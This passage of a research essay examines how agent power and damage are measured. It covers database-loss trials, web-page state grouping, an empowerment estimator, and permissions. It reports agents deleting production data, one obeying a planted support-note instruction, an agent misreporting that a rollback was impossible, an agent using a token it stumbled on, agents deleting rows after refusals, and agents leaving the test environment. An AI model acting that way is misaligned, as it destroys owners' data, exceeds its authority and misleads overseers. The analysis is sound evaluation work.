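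The description also leaves out notifications, analytics and caches, which Pysklo and colleagues treat as irrelevant because the agent can't see them. And a diff compares two moments without testing whether anyone could get from the second back to the first, as a measure of reachability must.

### Marker rows and a recovery drill

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) added that test in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*. They registered their hypotheses and main outcome in advance, then had small language models work on nine database engines, the programs that store data and carry out commands on it. The main experiment used four openly available models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Two more models worked on a subset of the tasks, bringing the total to 9,468 trials.

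Each trial took place in an invented online shop with a production area for live data and a staging area for testing. The agent received one of twelve core tasks. Four were routine, such as marking an order as shipped. The other eight, such as freeing disk space or cleaning up the staging area, contained a hazard that the request didn't mention. With three wordings, four models and three random seeds, this gave 432 trials per engine and permission setting.

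One row in fifty of the production data was a protected marker. The researchers identified each marker by a hash of its original fields, so a marker counted as lost if the agent deleted it or altered it beyond what the task required. A change that Agent-Diff would list as an update can therefore count as a loss here. Adding a new column doesn't affect the hash. After comparing the data from before and after the agent acted, the researchers checked what the engine's own undo features could restore and counted the remaining loss as permanent.

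The markers are a sample, much like the representative states that Krakovna and colleagues proposed for relative reachability, so they miss some damage. When the task was to fix a failing revenue report, agents deleted production orders in 19 of 612 trials without touching a marker. Also counting such deletions, dropped production tables and unrequested changes to other production tables raises the number of damaging trials from 612 to 698, out of 7,344.

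The table gives the percentage of trials with loss. The last two columns are for a least-privilege account, which can edit data but, on most engines, can't drop or empty whole tables.

| Engine | Default account, before drill | Default account, after drill | Default account, original rows only | Least privilege, after drill | Least privilege, original rows only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 14.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
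| ClickHouse | 15.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Kafka | 11.3 | 11.3 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MongoDB | 6.9 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MySQL | 15.3 | 15.3 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| OpenSearch | 10.9 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7 | 13.7 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| SQLite | 15.5 | 15.5 | 6.2 | no accounts | no accounts |
| Valkey | 13.2 | 13.2 | 11.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

ClickHouse had the highest loss of the nine engines before the drill and Cassandra the fourth highest, but they had the two lowest after it. By default, Cassandra takes a snapshot of a table before emptying or dropping it. Across both permission settings, agents caused loss in 83 Cassandra trials, and the snapshots undid the loss in all but one, where the agent had overwritten rows with an update. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds but keeps nothing when an agent empties a table or deletes rows from it.

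The researchers ran the drill seconds after the agent's commands. Eight minutes later, the dropped ClickHouse tables could not have been recovered. An accurate state for ClickHouse therefore has to include the time since the drop. Unlike the timestamp on the archived report, which separated situations that behaved alike, the time since the drop affects whether the tables can be recovered.

The zero for Cassandra needs some care because it comes from a reconstructed drill. Permanent loss was the registered outcome from the start, but the original runs hadn't stored drill results for Cassandra or ClickHouse. After seeing their first results, Kaya and colleagues reconstructed the drills by replaying each agent's successful commands on a fresh copy of the data. The replay matched the record in 193 of 194 trials, so the reconstruction looks sound. The other seven engines had no built-in undo to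 test.

MySQL's figure depends on how the researchers handled its log of changes. MySQL keeps this log by default, and anyone with the complete log can rebuild the data from it. The researchers loaded the shop's data with logging off and cleared the log before each trial, so there was nothing to replay. If the server had kept a complete log, some of MySQL's 15.3% might have been recoverable.

### Does a lost backup count as lost data?

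Under the default account, 392 trials ended in permanent loss. In 215 of them, the agent had destroyed markers only in a backup copy of the orders table, and the originals survived. Most of these (154) came from a task in which the agent was given a list of the five tables the application uses and told to remove anything else. The backup isn't on the list, so the agent was following the request literally. In the other 61, the agent was freeing disk space.

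If states are compared by content, those 215 trials lost nothing. Leaving them out also changes which engine looks worst. Valkey has the fourth-highest permanent loss overall, but the highest if only original rows count, because its agents mostly wiped the originals and the backup together.

The measured effect of least privilege also depends on whether the backup counts. On PostgreSQL, least privilege cuts loss from 13.7% to 5.1% if the backup counts, but loss stays at 4.9% if only original rows count. Least privilege also has almost no effect on original rows in MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse. On these engines, agents mostly destroyed originals with commands that the restricted account still allows. In 11 of PostgreSQL's 21 cases under the default account, the agent obeyed an instruction planted in a customer support note to delete all cancelled orders. On Valkey and Kafka, however, least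 privilege entirely prevents the loss of original rows, so the two descriptions agree.

The original-rows figure is the right one for determining which records exist today, but for reachability it repeats the mistake of merging files that have a backup with files that don't. Counting by content also makes blame depend on the order of deletion. If two agents each delete one of two copies, the agent that deletes second gets all the blame.

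The registered outcome, by contrast, records only whether a trial lost any marker, so destroying a spare copy scores the same as destroying the only copy. Counting copies would distinguish the two, but someone would still have to decide how much less it matters to lose a spare than to lose the last copy.

A scripted part of the study, with no model involved, shows the value of a separate copy. The researchers ran 22 mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. Without a backup, between 15 and 18 of them caused permanent loss on each engine. With the vendor's minimum backup, none did, although on MySQL and MariaDB an administrator account created by one of the mistakes survived the restore. Kaya and colleagues say this confirms that the backup recipes work but shouldn't be read as an estimate, because they made the backup just before the mistake, with no new orders in between.

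### Missing tables, empty tables and renamed tables

Least privilege can make one state unreachable while leaving a very similar one reachable. An agent on PostgreSQL that may not drop or truncate a table can still delete its rows. In the disk-space task, agents that had been refused in this way then deleted rows from the same table in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. The restriction removes a state only if the table's name is part of the state, because a missing table and an empty one are the same state if only rows count.

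In one ClickHouse trial, the agent renamed the orders table to "orders_old", with every row intact, and never changed it back. Although the researchers had identified their markers by content, the scoring program searched for them under the original table name, so it recorded a permanent loss. The application would have failed to find its orders, but a second rename should have fixed that, so calling the loss permanent seems wrong. The drill tried only the engine's special recovery features, none of which applies to a rename. Without this trial, ClickHouse's loss falls from 3.9% to 3.7%.

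Acting on the wrong database caused far more loss on Valkey, which numbers its databases instead of naming them. The researchers had put production data in database 0, where every connection starts, and told the agent so. Agents cleaning the staging area often forgot to switch to database 1. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials with losses, the agent sent a command to empty the current database and wiped production. The same mistake would have failed on the SQL engines, because their sessions don't open inside the production data. In another 15 Valkey trials, the agent used a command that empties every database, so the layout made no difference.

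How states are described also affects whether engines or models appear to matter more. If damage means issuing any command that deletes or updates data, the gap between the highest and lowest engines is 4.1 times the gap between the highest and lowest models. But that measure includes edits the task asked for. On four hazard tasks that don't request such changes, the ratio is about 1. For permanent loss, the ratio is 1.13, with an interval that includes 1.

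All these rates come from small, compressed models running on one laptop with invented data. Frontier models might make fewer mistakes, or different ones. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, the models completed only 8% to 26% of routine tasks under the default account, so the rates for those engines partly reflect the models' limited ability. The 432 trials behind each rate are far from independent, because they come from twelve tasks and repeating a trial with another seed usually gave the same outcome. When Kaya and colleagues compared whole tasks instead of trials, they found no statistically reliable effect of least privilege on original rows on any engine. They also separated original rows from backups only after seeing the results, and they report no human check of the scoring program. These limitations don't weaken the comparison between descriptions, because the same trials are scored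 under each one.

### Reachable by whom?

The reachability formula takes the best result over all policies without specifying whose policies they are. Restricting it to the policies that one party can carry out, with its own commands and permissions, gives each party its own score. The choice of party changes how Cassandra and ClickHouse compare. Recovering a dropped ClickHouse table takes an ordinary database command, which the agent could have sent itself. Loading a Cassandra snapshot takes a separate command-line tool, and the agents had no command line. If recovery means recovery by the operator, the person or company running the system, Cassandra lost data in 0% of trials and ClickHouse in 3.9%. If it means recovery by the agent, Cassandra's figure is close to its original 14.4%, since agents could at most retype rows they had already read, and ClickHouse does much better.

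The agent's policies are the natural choice for measuring the agent's own power. A measure of damage concerns what the owners have lost, so it should use the actions available to them. Relative reachability was designed to measure damage, but its formula uses the agent's policies, so an operator's undo button counts only if the model treats the operator's response as part of the environment.

Three accidental deletions show how widely the parties' accounts can differ. In July 2025, an AI agent on Replit, a platform for building apps by instructing an AI, deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, during a freeze on changes. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin soon reported, in posts reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data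 manually, and SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup. In all three accounts, the data was recoverable without any special effort by the agent.

An agent's statement is therefore poor evidence of what can be recovered. In the database study, the agent gave no usable account of the damage in at least 20% of the trials where damage occurred, mostly because it ran out of turns before reporting.

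A rollback also returns the operator to an earlier checkpoint rather than to the moment before the accident. According to Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, it discards every change made after that checkpoint, including the conversation with the AI. The operator can reach only past states that somebody saved. On the hosting platform Railway, an ordinary backup restores one fixed moment, while an archived change log lets the operator restore any moment it covers. Restoring an ordinary backup deletes any newer ones, so an operator who recovers hastily can lose better copies.

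In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes how, in February 2026, he lost the DataTalks.Club course platform and two and a half years of students' work, which he could not recover alone. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers according to a file listing what it manages. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform started building duplicates of everything. He asked a coding agent to remove the duplicates and then gave it an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current list with an older one that included the live platform, and told Terraform to destroy everything on the list. With the newer list, the same command would have removed only the duplicates.

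Grigorev's automatic backups disappeared too. A guide from the UK's Ministry of Justice explains that Amazon's database service deletes automatic snapshots along with their database but keeps manual ones. His console still listed the previous night's backup as an event, but he couldn't open it. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

With discounting, the score for that recovery depends on the length of a step. At γ_r = 0.9, a state that takes 24 hours to reach has a reachability of 0.9 if a step is a day and about 0.08 if a step is an hour.

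In an April 2026 case, the agent, the operator and the provider could each reach different states. The operator, PocketOS, sells booking software to car rental companies and kept its data on Railway, the provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent hit a login problem in the staging area, found an access token in an unrelated file, and deleted the storage volume that held the production database and the volume's own backups. More than 30 hours later, Crane had restored a three-month-old copy and was rebuilding recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway couldn't have rebuilt those bookings, so the operator could reach a state that the provider couldn't.

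Railway could restore the deleted data even though Crane couldn't. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Good Morning America (2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the company restored the data within 30 minutes of the two making contact. An evaluator relying on the operator's view would have reported three months of lost bookings on the Saturday and none on the Sunday.

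How soon a deletion took effect also depended on the interface. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

Even the provider's reach is hard to determine. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer deleted the wrong volume through the same interface and asked in *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) whether any internal backup existed. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. After PocketOS got its data back, a third customer cited that recovery in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad) and asked for the same check. A score for what the provider can reach would have to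 include the chance that its staff agree to look for a backup. Crane had complained in public to a large audience, but these cases are too few to tell whether that led to the recovery.

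## When are two web pages or two text replies the same state?

A database row can be identified by its key, but a web page can't be reliably identified by its address. The content at one address can change every hour, and a hundred addresses can show what any reader would call the same page. Text replies from software tools are even harder to identify because the same fact can be worded in many ways. If every new page or sentence counts as a new state, the list of states keeps growing and almost none of them occur twice.

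People who run automated tests on websites faced this problem long before anyone scored AI agents. They use crawlers, programs that click through a site and map its pages. A crawler that can't recognise a page it has already tested may keep testing it until time runs out.

### Clones, near-duplicates and distinct pages

Yandrapally, Stocco and Mesbah (2020), in *Near-Duplicate Detection in Web App Model Inference*, crawled thousands of randomly chosen websites and examined 1,000 random pairs of pages, each pair from a single site. Judging the pages as a human tester would, they classified 284 pairs as distinct because one page offered a function or content that the other lacked. Another 441 pairs were clones, with no perceptible difference. The remaining 275 were near-duplicates, which differed without offering new functions or content.

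Near-duplicates come in three kinds. Cosmetic near-duplicates differ only in something like an advertisement or a background image. Dynamic-data near-duplicates fill the same template with different contents, such as the details of two phones in an online shop. Structural near-duplicates differ because one page has extra elements that repeat what the other already offers, such as a list of 21 phones instead of 20. Of the 275 near-duplicates, 219 were of the dynamic-data kind.

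These labels suit testers, who want to exercise each function of a site once, but they are much less suitable for measuring influence. Suppose an agent can order any one of 20 phones, and each order ends on a confirmation page built from the same template. The agent's choice carries 4.3 bits if each confirmation is a separate state, and zero bits if all 20 are near-duplicates that count as one state. Testers are right to merge the pages because the same code produces them all, but the difference between them matters to a customer who receives the wrong phone.

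### Addresses, thresholds, fragments and embeddings

Grouping pages by address takes the least computation. *SynWeaver* (2026), a method for generating training tasks for web agents, treats two pages with different addresses as different states. If the addresses match, it deletes every digit from the pages' accessibility trees, the text outlines that browsers supply to screen readers, and compares them line by line. Pages with enough matching lines count as the same state. If too few lines match, a vision-language model can still merge the two after comparing their screenshots.

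Deleting digits stops clocks and visitor counters from creating new states, but a transfer of $50 and a transfer of $500 can then end in the same state. The screenshot check wouldn't separate them, because it only merges pages that the text comparison has failed to match.

Most older methods compute a distance between two pages and merge them if it falls below a threshold. Yandrapally and colleagues tested ten such distances, based on the pages' text, HTML structure or screenshots, with thresholds chosen from their labelled pairs. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of its classifications that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect method. The ten methods averaged 0.58 on other pairs from the same collection of websites, but only 0.43 on nine open-source applications, where random guessing scored 0.32. Fitting the thresholds to each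 application improved the crawlers' maps by 34% on average, but required labelling that application's pages first.

Even within one application, there may be no threshold that works. *Fragment-Based Test Generation For Web Apps* (Yandrapally and Mesbah, 2021) gives the example of an address book with no entries, one entry, and several. A tester would merge the last two but keep the empty book separate, because it has no entry to select. But by seven of the ten distance measures, the one-entry page is closer to the empty page than to the several-entry page, and by the other three it is equally far from both. Any threshold loose enough to merge the one-entry and several-entry pages therefore also merges the one-entry page with the empty one.

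FragGen, an alternative to comparing whole pages, cuts each page into nested rectangles and compares those. Two pages with the same structure and appearance are clones. If only the appearance differs, they are dynamic-data near-duplicates. If the structure differs, FragGen takes the smallest rectangle around each change and searches the other page for an equivalent. If every change has an equivalent, the pages are structural near-duplicates. For example, an extra row in the address book is equivalent to the existing row. If any change has no equivalent, the pages are distinct. On 86,165 labelled pairs, FragGen detected 123% more near-duplicates than whole-page methods did on average.

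FragGen reproduces the testers' labels well here, but using those labels to measure damage gives an odd result. An agent that deletes 999 of 1,000 addresses leaves a near-duplicate of the original page, and only deleting the last address creates a distinct page. Breaking the first of the hundred vases produced about half of the penalty, whereas here the last deletion would produce all of it.

*Neural Embeddings for Web Testing* (Kanaththage, Starace and colleagues, 2023) introduces WebEmbed, a method that compares pages using neural networks. One network turns a page's tags and text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar documents near each other. A second network, trained on the human labels for the nine applications, classifies pairs of embeddings as near-duplicate or distinct. The best version had an F1 of 0.96 at detecting near-duplicates, against 0.76 for FragGen.

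That figure probably overstates how well the method works. Kanaththage and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each application on 80% of its pairs. Each page belongs to many pairs, so nearly every page in the test pairs must also have appeared in training. When they used the classifiers to build maps, the average F1 was 0.81, and the map of the address book missed half of the distinct pages. The grouping also depended on the second network's training objective. With the same embeddings but a different objective, the score for detecting near-duplicates fell from 0.96 to 0.77.

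### Six groupings of the same pages

In *Understanding Automated Web GUI Testing*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of grouping method affects the program that uses it. They combined six grouping methods with two explorers on six open-source web applications. Crawljax, a model-based explorer, keeps a map of states and works through the elements it hasn't yet clicked in each one. WebExplor uses reinforcement learning. For each state, it keeps a table of how promising each element is, and it raises an element's value when clicking it leads to a new state. The researchers ran each combination five times, for 30 minutes each time, and scored it by the share of branches in the application's browser-side code that the explorer caused to run.

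String comparison, the finest-grained method, counts two pages as different if their HTML differs. Gestalt treats every new address as a new state and otherwise compares the pages' tags. RTED counts the edits needed to turn one page's tree of tags into the other's, and PDiff compares screenshots. WebEmbed and Judge use learned embeddings. Liu and colleagues also applied all six methods to the pages the two explorers collected under their default settings. The table gives the total state counts over the six applications and the average coverage.

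| Grouping method | States in Crawljax's pages | Crawljax coverage | States in WebExplor's pages | WebExplor coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison | 8,022 | 49.1% | 6,376 | 47.3% |
| PDiff | 1,327 | 39.4% | 278 | 45.7% |
| RTED | 1,091 | 51.1% | 1,216 | 49.1% |
| Gestalt | 646 | 46.5% | 147 | 52.5% |
| Judge | 490 | 54.2% | 502 | 51.8% |
| WebEmbed | 70 | 45.6% | 72 | 53.5% |

String comparison finds over a hundred times as many states as WebEmbed in the same pages. In the pages Crawljax collected from Retroboard, an application for running team meetings, string comparison finds 3,774 states and WebEmbed finds 6. An agent that could reach any of these states at will would have 11.9 bits of empowerment under string comparison and 2.6 under WebEmbed.

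The choice of method can also reverse which application appears to have more states. String comparison finds nine times as many states in Retroboard as in Pagekit, a publishing system, but WebEmbed finds nearly three times as many in Pagekit as in Retroboard. The methods also can't be ranked consistently from fine to coarse, because PDiff finds more states than RTED in Pagekit (565 against 90) but fewer in Splittypie, an application for sharing expenses (27 against 233).

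Liu and colleagues conclude that model-based explorers do best when pages are grouped strictly into many states, and reinforcement learners do best with fewer states. Their explanation is plausible. If a grouping wrongly merges pages, Crawljax, a model-based explorer, treats an untested page as tested and stops early. WebExplor, a reinforcement learner, learns a separate table for every state, so with thousands of states it has too little experience of each and clicks almost at random. With few states, it can reuse what it learned about a menu that appears on every page.

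The number of states can't fully explain the results, though. Crawljax did better with Judge's 490 states than with string comparison's 8,022, and worst with PDiff's 1,327. Which pages a method merges evidently matters too. Six applications are also a small sample, and WebExplor's two best methods differ by only one percentage point.

Crawljax covered less code with WebEmbed than with string comparison, but it exposed 38 distinct errors instead of 30. It also exposed 38 with Judge. Visiting more states did not always mean running more code. On a map of Pagekit built with Judge, WebExplor visited 66% of the states and ran 24% of the code, while Crawljax visited 31% of the states and ran 33% of the code. Some states give access to far more code than others, and an action can run new code without changing the state.

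Liu and colleagues also tested an explorer driven by the language model GPT-4o, treating the history in its prompt as another kind of state description. A description of every page visited gave 33.5% coverage, the same as no history, partly because the model tended to copy whatever its prompt repeated. Short notes on which functions the explorer had tested in the last 20 steps gave 51.3%.

Sometimes, however, a coarser description loses almost nothing. *Model-based Automated Testing of JavaScript Web Applications via Longer Test Sequences* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of grouping pages into states on 21 applications. The coarser one cut the average number of states from 87.2 to 41.0, while line coverage went from 84.5% to 84.4%. In a game called speedyeater, about 176 states became 5, and coverage fell by less than a percentage point. The finer grouping had included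 random values that the testing tool itself assigned to page elements, such as a hidden attribute of a checkbox. These were easy to leave out because nobody needed to tell them apart.

### Estimating empowerment without a list of states

With language-model agents, the same state can also be worded in different ways. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe one state, but a program that compares strings counts two. Song and colleagues developed EELMA, a method that estimates effective empowerment directly from recorded text. Effective empowerment is the information that an agent's actual actions carry about later states. EELMA doesn't need a list of states or a yes-or-no judgment about whether two texts describe the same state.

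EELMA samples triples from records of the agent's runs. Each triple contains an observation, the action the agent took next, and an observation from a random number of steps later. A pretrained text encoder turns each text into an embedding, which a small trainable network then compresses (to 32 numbers in these experiments).

The next step is contrastive training. Two further networks receive an observation and a batch of later observations, only one of which actually followed it, and they learn to give that one a higher score than the others. EELMA trains two versions of the score, one from the observation alone and one from the observation and the action together. The estimate is the average difference between them:

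$$\widehat{\mathcal{E}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(z_o,z_a)^{\top}\psi(z_{o_*})-\phi(z_o)^{\top}\psi(z_{o_*})\right]$$

Here z_o, z_a and z_{o_*} are the compressed embeddings of the observation, the action and the later observation, φ and ψ are the trained networks, and each product is a score. The difference is large when knowing the action makes the true later observation much easier to pick out, and near zero when the action is irrelevant. With ideal training, each difference is the logarithm of the factor by which knowing the action multiplies the probability of the later observation, and the average of these differences is effective empowerment. Real training leaves errors, and some estimates for particular actions are negative, although true mutual information can't be.

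This procedure treats two texts as the same state to the extent that the trained networks give them similar numbers, and has no separate test for whether they match. Training pushes in a sensible direction, because the networks get better at identifying what follows by separating situations with different futures, not by separating two wordings of one situation. But they learn only from futures that occurred in the records, so training doesn't teach them to use a difference that never affected what the agent did or received.

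### The paraphrase test

Song and colleagues tested the method on two games whose true states they could count. In Gridworld, an agent moves among boxes on a small grid. The Tower of Hanoi, with four disks on three rods, has 81 configurations. They instructed a small language model to reword the observations, varying its language as much as possible. The table gives the root-mean-square error for individual states and the average empowerment, in bits.

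| Method | Gridworld error | Hanoi error | Gridworld average | Hanoi average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting true states | reference | reference | 0.134 | 0.295 |
| EELMA, fixed wording | 0.056 | 0.158 | 0.149 | 0.223 |
| Counting reworded strings | 0.302 | 0.438 | 0.011 | 0.082 |
| EELMA, reworded text | 0.048 | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.025 |

Splitting the archive into nine labelled states raised its score, but treating each distinct string as a separate state gives averages that are far too low, because rewording splits the starting points as well as the outcomes. A sentence that occurs once in the records comes with only one action, so there is no variation from which to measure influence, and the sentence contributes zero bits. This effect would disappear with unlimited records, which no evaluator has.

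EELMA clearly passes the test in Gridworld, but its Hanoi figures are hard to reconcile. After rewording, its average estimate is 0.025 bits, while the true figure is 0.295, a gap of 0.27. The reported root-mean-square error is 0.127, but it can't be smaller than the average error over the same states. Perhaps the averages and the error were computed with different weights on the states, or come from different runs. Song and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that rewording substantially degrades the Hanoi estimates, and that the result depends on how faithfully the rewording preserves the disks' positions. A reworded sentence that loses a disk no longer describes the same state, and no encoder could be expected to recover the missing information.

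The choice of encoder also changes the estimate. On the reworded Gridworld, the error was 0.054 bits with E5-Small, 0.045 with the larger E5-Base and 0.034 with MiniLM, the smallest of the three. Adapting the encoder to the task mattered more. Without fine-tuning, E5-Small had an error of 0.107 bits, about four-fifths of the true average of 0.134 bits. Light fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.056 bits, but heavier fine-tuning made training collapse. These comparisons all come from Gridworld. For real web pages, Song and colleagues used a much larger encoder and had no true state counts to check it against.

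### Outside websites and error messages

They compared the web scores with task performance instead. They tested agents on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all of which newer models have since overtaken. On three of the four sites, models with higher empowerment also tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth site, a shop, showed no clear relationship, possibly because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than reaching pages.

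Pooling all 16 combinations of model and site lowers the correlation to 0.39. GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.71 bits on the copy of Reddit and 0.46 on a shop's administration pages, where it earned more reward. Comparisons between two models on one site therefore look more trustworthy than comparisons of one model across two sites.

EELMA responded when an agent typed a valid password, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out influence over other agents' beliefs. Two of its other failures depend on which texts count as different outcomes.

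Qwen did poorly on the Reddit tasks, but its power score was about as high as those of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs (40.6%), it had left the test copy of Reddit for outside addresses, mostly the real Reddit. Each outside page added to the variety of places its actions could lead. Song and colleagues call the resulting score artificially inflated, which is fair if the score is supposed to predict success at the assigned tasks. But the agent did reach those pages, and an evaluator worried about agents leaving their test environment would want to know that. Merging all outside pages into a single state would still record that the agent had left, without giving it credit for each page it reached. The evaluator would still have to decide how to treat the 49 visits to a blank browser page, which also counted as outside.

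The other failure occurred in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents that call software tools. Song and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen2.5 on it. On the airline tasks, the score rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did reward. On the retail tasks, where the models passed only 3% to 7% of the time, the order of the scores reversed. The smaller models invented many different invalid tool calls and got many different error messages back. Because the error message depended on the call, the action carried information about the next reply, which EELMA counted as influence.

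This resembles a log that records failed attempts, where an agent gains bits from commands that the system refuses. Merging all replies that leave the shop's database unchanged would remove the credit for errors, but it would also remove the credit for looking up a customer's order, which changes nothing in the database and is often needed for a refund. To avoid this, an evaluator would have to distinguish useful replies from useless ones, which is close to writing down the agent's goals.

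An action can also leave a trace in the next text without causing an error. At each step, the prompt for a WebArena agent repeats the agent's previous action. An evaluator who embedded the whole prompt would find that every action affects the next observation, even when the page doesn't change.

### What fixes a learned grouping?

An evaluator who uses an encoder doesn't have to write a rule, but the encoder still has to be trained to some standard. WebEmbed's standard comes from testers' opinions about which pages offer the same functions. *Region4Web* (2026), which divides web pages into regions by purpose, uses a proprietary language model's annotations as training data because, according to the paper, no rule can derive how a page is organised. A different annotator could divide the same page differently.

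Human agreement is a reasonable check on such groupings. *GUITAR* (2026), which diagnoses failures in agents that operate graphical interfaces, found that grouping pages by visual or textual similarity misses whether they behave consistently. It had five annotators evaluate 71 of its own states. Agreement between annotators would show that people share an idea of what a page is for, but not that this idea is the right one for measuring power, since five testers could all agree that the 20 phone orders are one state.

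EELMA has no such labels. Its grouping depends on the text the encoder learned from, the contrastive objective and the recorded runs. If an evaluator trains it separately on each agent's runs, the agents' scores rest on different groupings, and part of the gap between the scores may come from the encoders. Using one trained encoder for both agents would remove that problem and make the comparison repeatable, but another encoder could still produce a different grouping.

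A written rule is also easier to criticise than a learned encoder. Anyone who reads *SynWeaver*'s procedure can see that it deletes digits and think of a payment for which that is a mistake. With a learned encoder, such mistakes can only be found by testing. The paraphrase test does half of this by covering the same facts in different words, but a test is also needed for different facts in nearly the same words, such as two refund notices that differ in one digit of the account number. Gridworld includes similar cases, because its positions differ by single digits, but its observations are one sentence long, and one digit is a much smaller part of a full web page.

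Some differences don't appear in the text. An "order placed" page can look the same whether the shop charged the card once or twice. Identical texts get identical embeddings, so no encoder can separate the two situations from that page alone. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) avoids this by generating synthetic websites with explicit internal states. Each state consists of a page and the values of a set of variables, and written rules determine what every action does to them. An evaluator can then read the state directly instead of inferring it from what the agent receives. But whoever builds the site chooses the variables, and if none records the number of charges, one charge and two charges are still the same state.

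## Are accounts and permissions part of the state?

Two agents can receive a page with identical text even when only one has permission to edit it. The difference lies in an account's role, a login, or a token (a string that a program attaches to its commands to prove what it may do). An evaluator can record this difference in the environment's state, in the list of commands the agent can use, or in the agent itself.

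### Three models of one upgrade

Suppose a shop sells an item at one of four prices. The agent starts with a read-only account, but it can press a button that makes it an editor, and an editor can set any of the four prices in one step. No command makes the account read-only again. The button sends the agent a fixed editor token, and the shop accepts price changes from anyone who attaches that token.

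If the role is a variable in the environment's state, there are eight states, one for each combination of price and role. A reader can stay as it is or become an editor and set any of the four prices, so it can reach five states, while an editor can reach only four.

If the role determines the available actions, the states are the four prices. A reader has no command that changes the price, so it can reach only one state. The upgrade replaces this model with one that has more commands, in which the agent can reach all four states. The button appears in neither model, because pressing it doesn't change the price.

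If the token is part of the agent, like something it remembers, the states are again the four prices. Any agent can send any text to the shop, and the shop responds the same way whichever agent sends it. Reachability, POWER and maximum empowerment are calculated for the best policy, which can attach the right token even if the agent has never seen it. So the agent can reach all four states before and after the upgrade.

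The table gives the scores before and after the upgrade, with POWER calculated for γ close to 1 and uniform random rewards, as in the archive example.

| Where the role is | Reachable states | Two-step empowerment, in bits | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the environment's state | 5 of 8, then 4 of 8 | 2.32, then 2 | 5/6, then 4/5 |
| In the available actions | 1 of 4, then 4 of 4 | 0, then 2 | 1/2, then 4/5 |
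| In the agent | 4 of 4, then 4 of 4 | 2, then 2 | 4/5, then 4/5 |

The same upgrade from reader to editor can slightly reduce the agent's power, greatly increase it, or leave it unchanged. The reduction occurs because being a reader counts as a separate outcome, and an editor can't go back to it. Relative reachability also counts the upgrade as damage, with a loss of 1/8.

There is good reason to include the agent's role in the state if the role can change while the agent works. The same command has different effects for readers and editors, so merging states that differ only in role breaks the lumpability condition. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly describes access rights as dynamic states that last only while the agent meets certain trust conditions.

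But a variable can be part of the state without counting as an outcome. If the evaluator tracks the role but counts only prices as outcomes, one-step empowerment is 0 bits for a reader and 2 bits for an editor, and two-step empowerment is 2 bits for both. These figures seem right, because the button always works and the upgrade saves the agent only one step.

If an administrator has to approve the upgrade, the three models also give different reachability figures for a reader. Suppose the agent may ask once and has a 30% chance of approval. With the role in the state, each of the other three prices has an undiscounted reachability of 0.3. With the role in the available actions, reachability is 0 until the administrator approves. With the token in the agent, reachability is 1 throughout. An evaluator could exclude policies that use tokens the agent doesn't hold, but the third model would then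 give the same figures as the second.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

The role the system enforces can also differ from what the agent's user has authorised. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) keeps permissions in a graph separate from the environment's state, and treats the same action as legitimate or not depending on who authorised it and for what purpose. The benchmark in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) leaves unauthorised actions technically possible to test whether agents take them.

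*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority, and that almost none offered a way to let permissions expire or to revoke them as circumstances change. An agent may therefore keep a role long after the user's consent has lapsed.

If the shop's owner gives the agent an editor account but tells it only to read prices, the agent is able to reach four prices but is allowed to reach only one. A power score should use four, because an instruction not to change the price doesn't remove the ability to change it.

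### Logging in to a test shop

Song and colleagues tested whether EELMA, their estimate of effective empowerment from recorded text, changes when an agent gains access. They modified WebArena's shopping-administration site so that the agent had to log in with details the test environment supplied. GPT-4o with one step of memory logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Without memory, it failed to log in during all 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini with one step of memory failed in all 182.

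All three agents had the same site and the same commands, so they would have equal power under a measure that assumes the best policy, and only their effective empowerment could differ.

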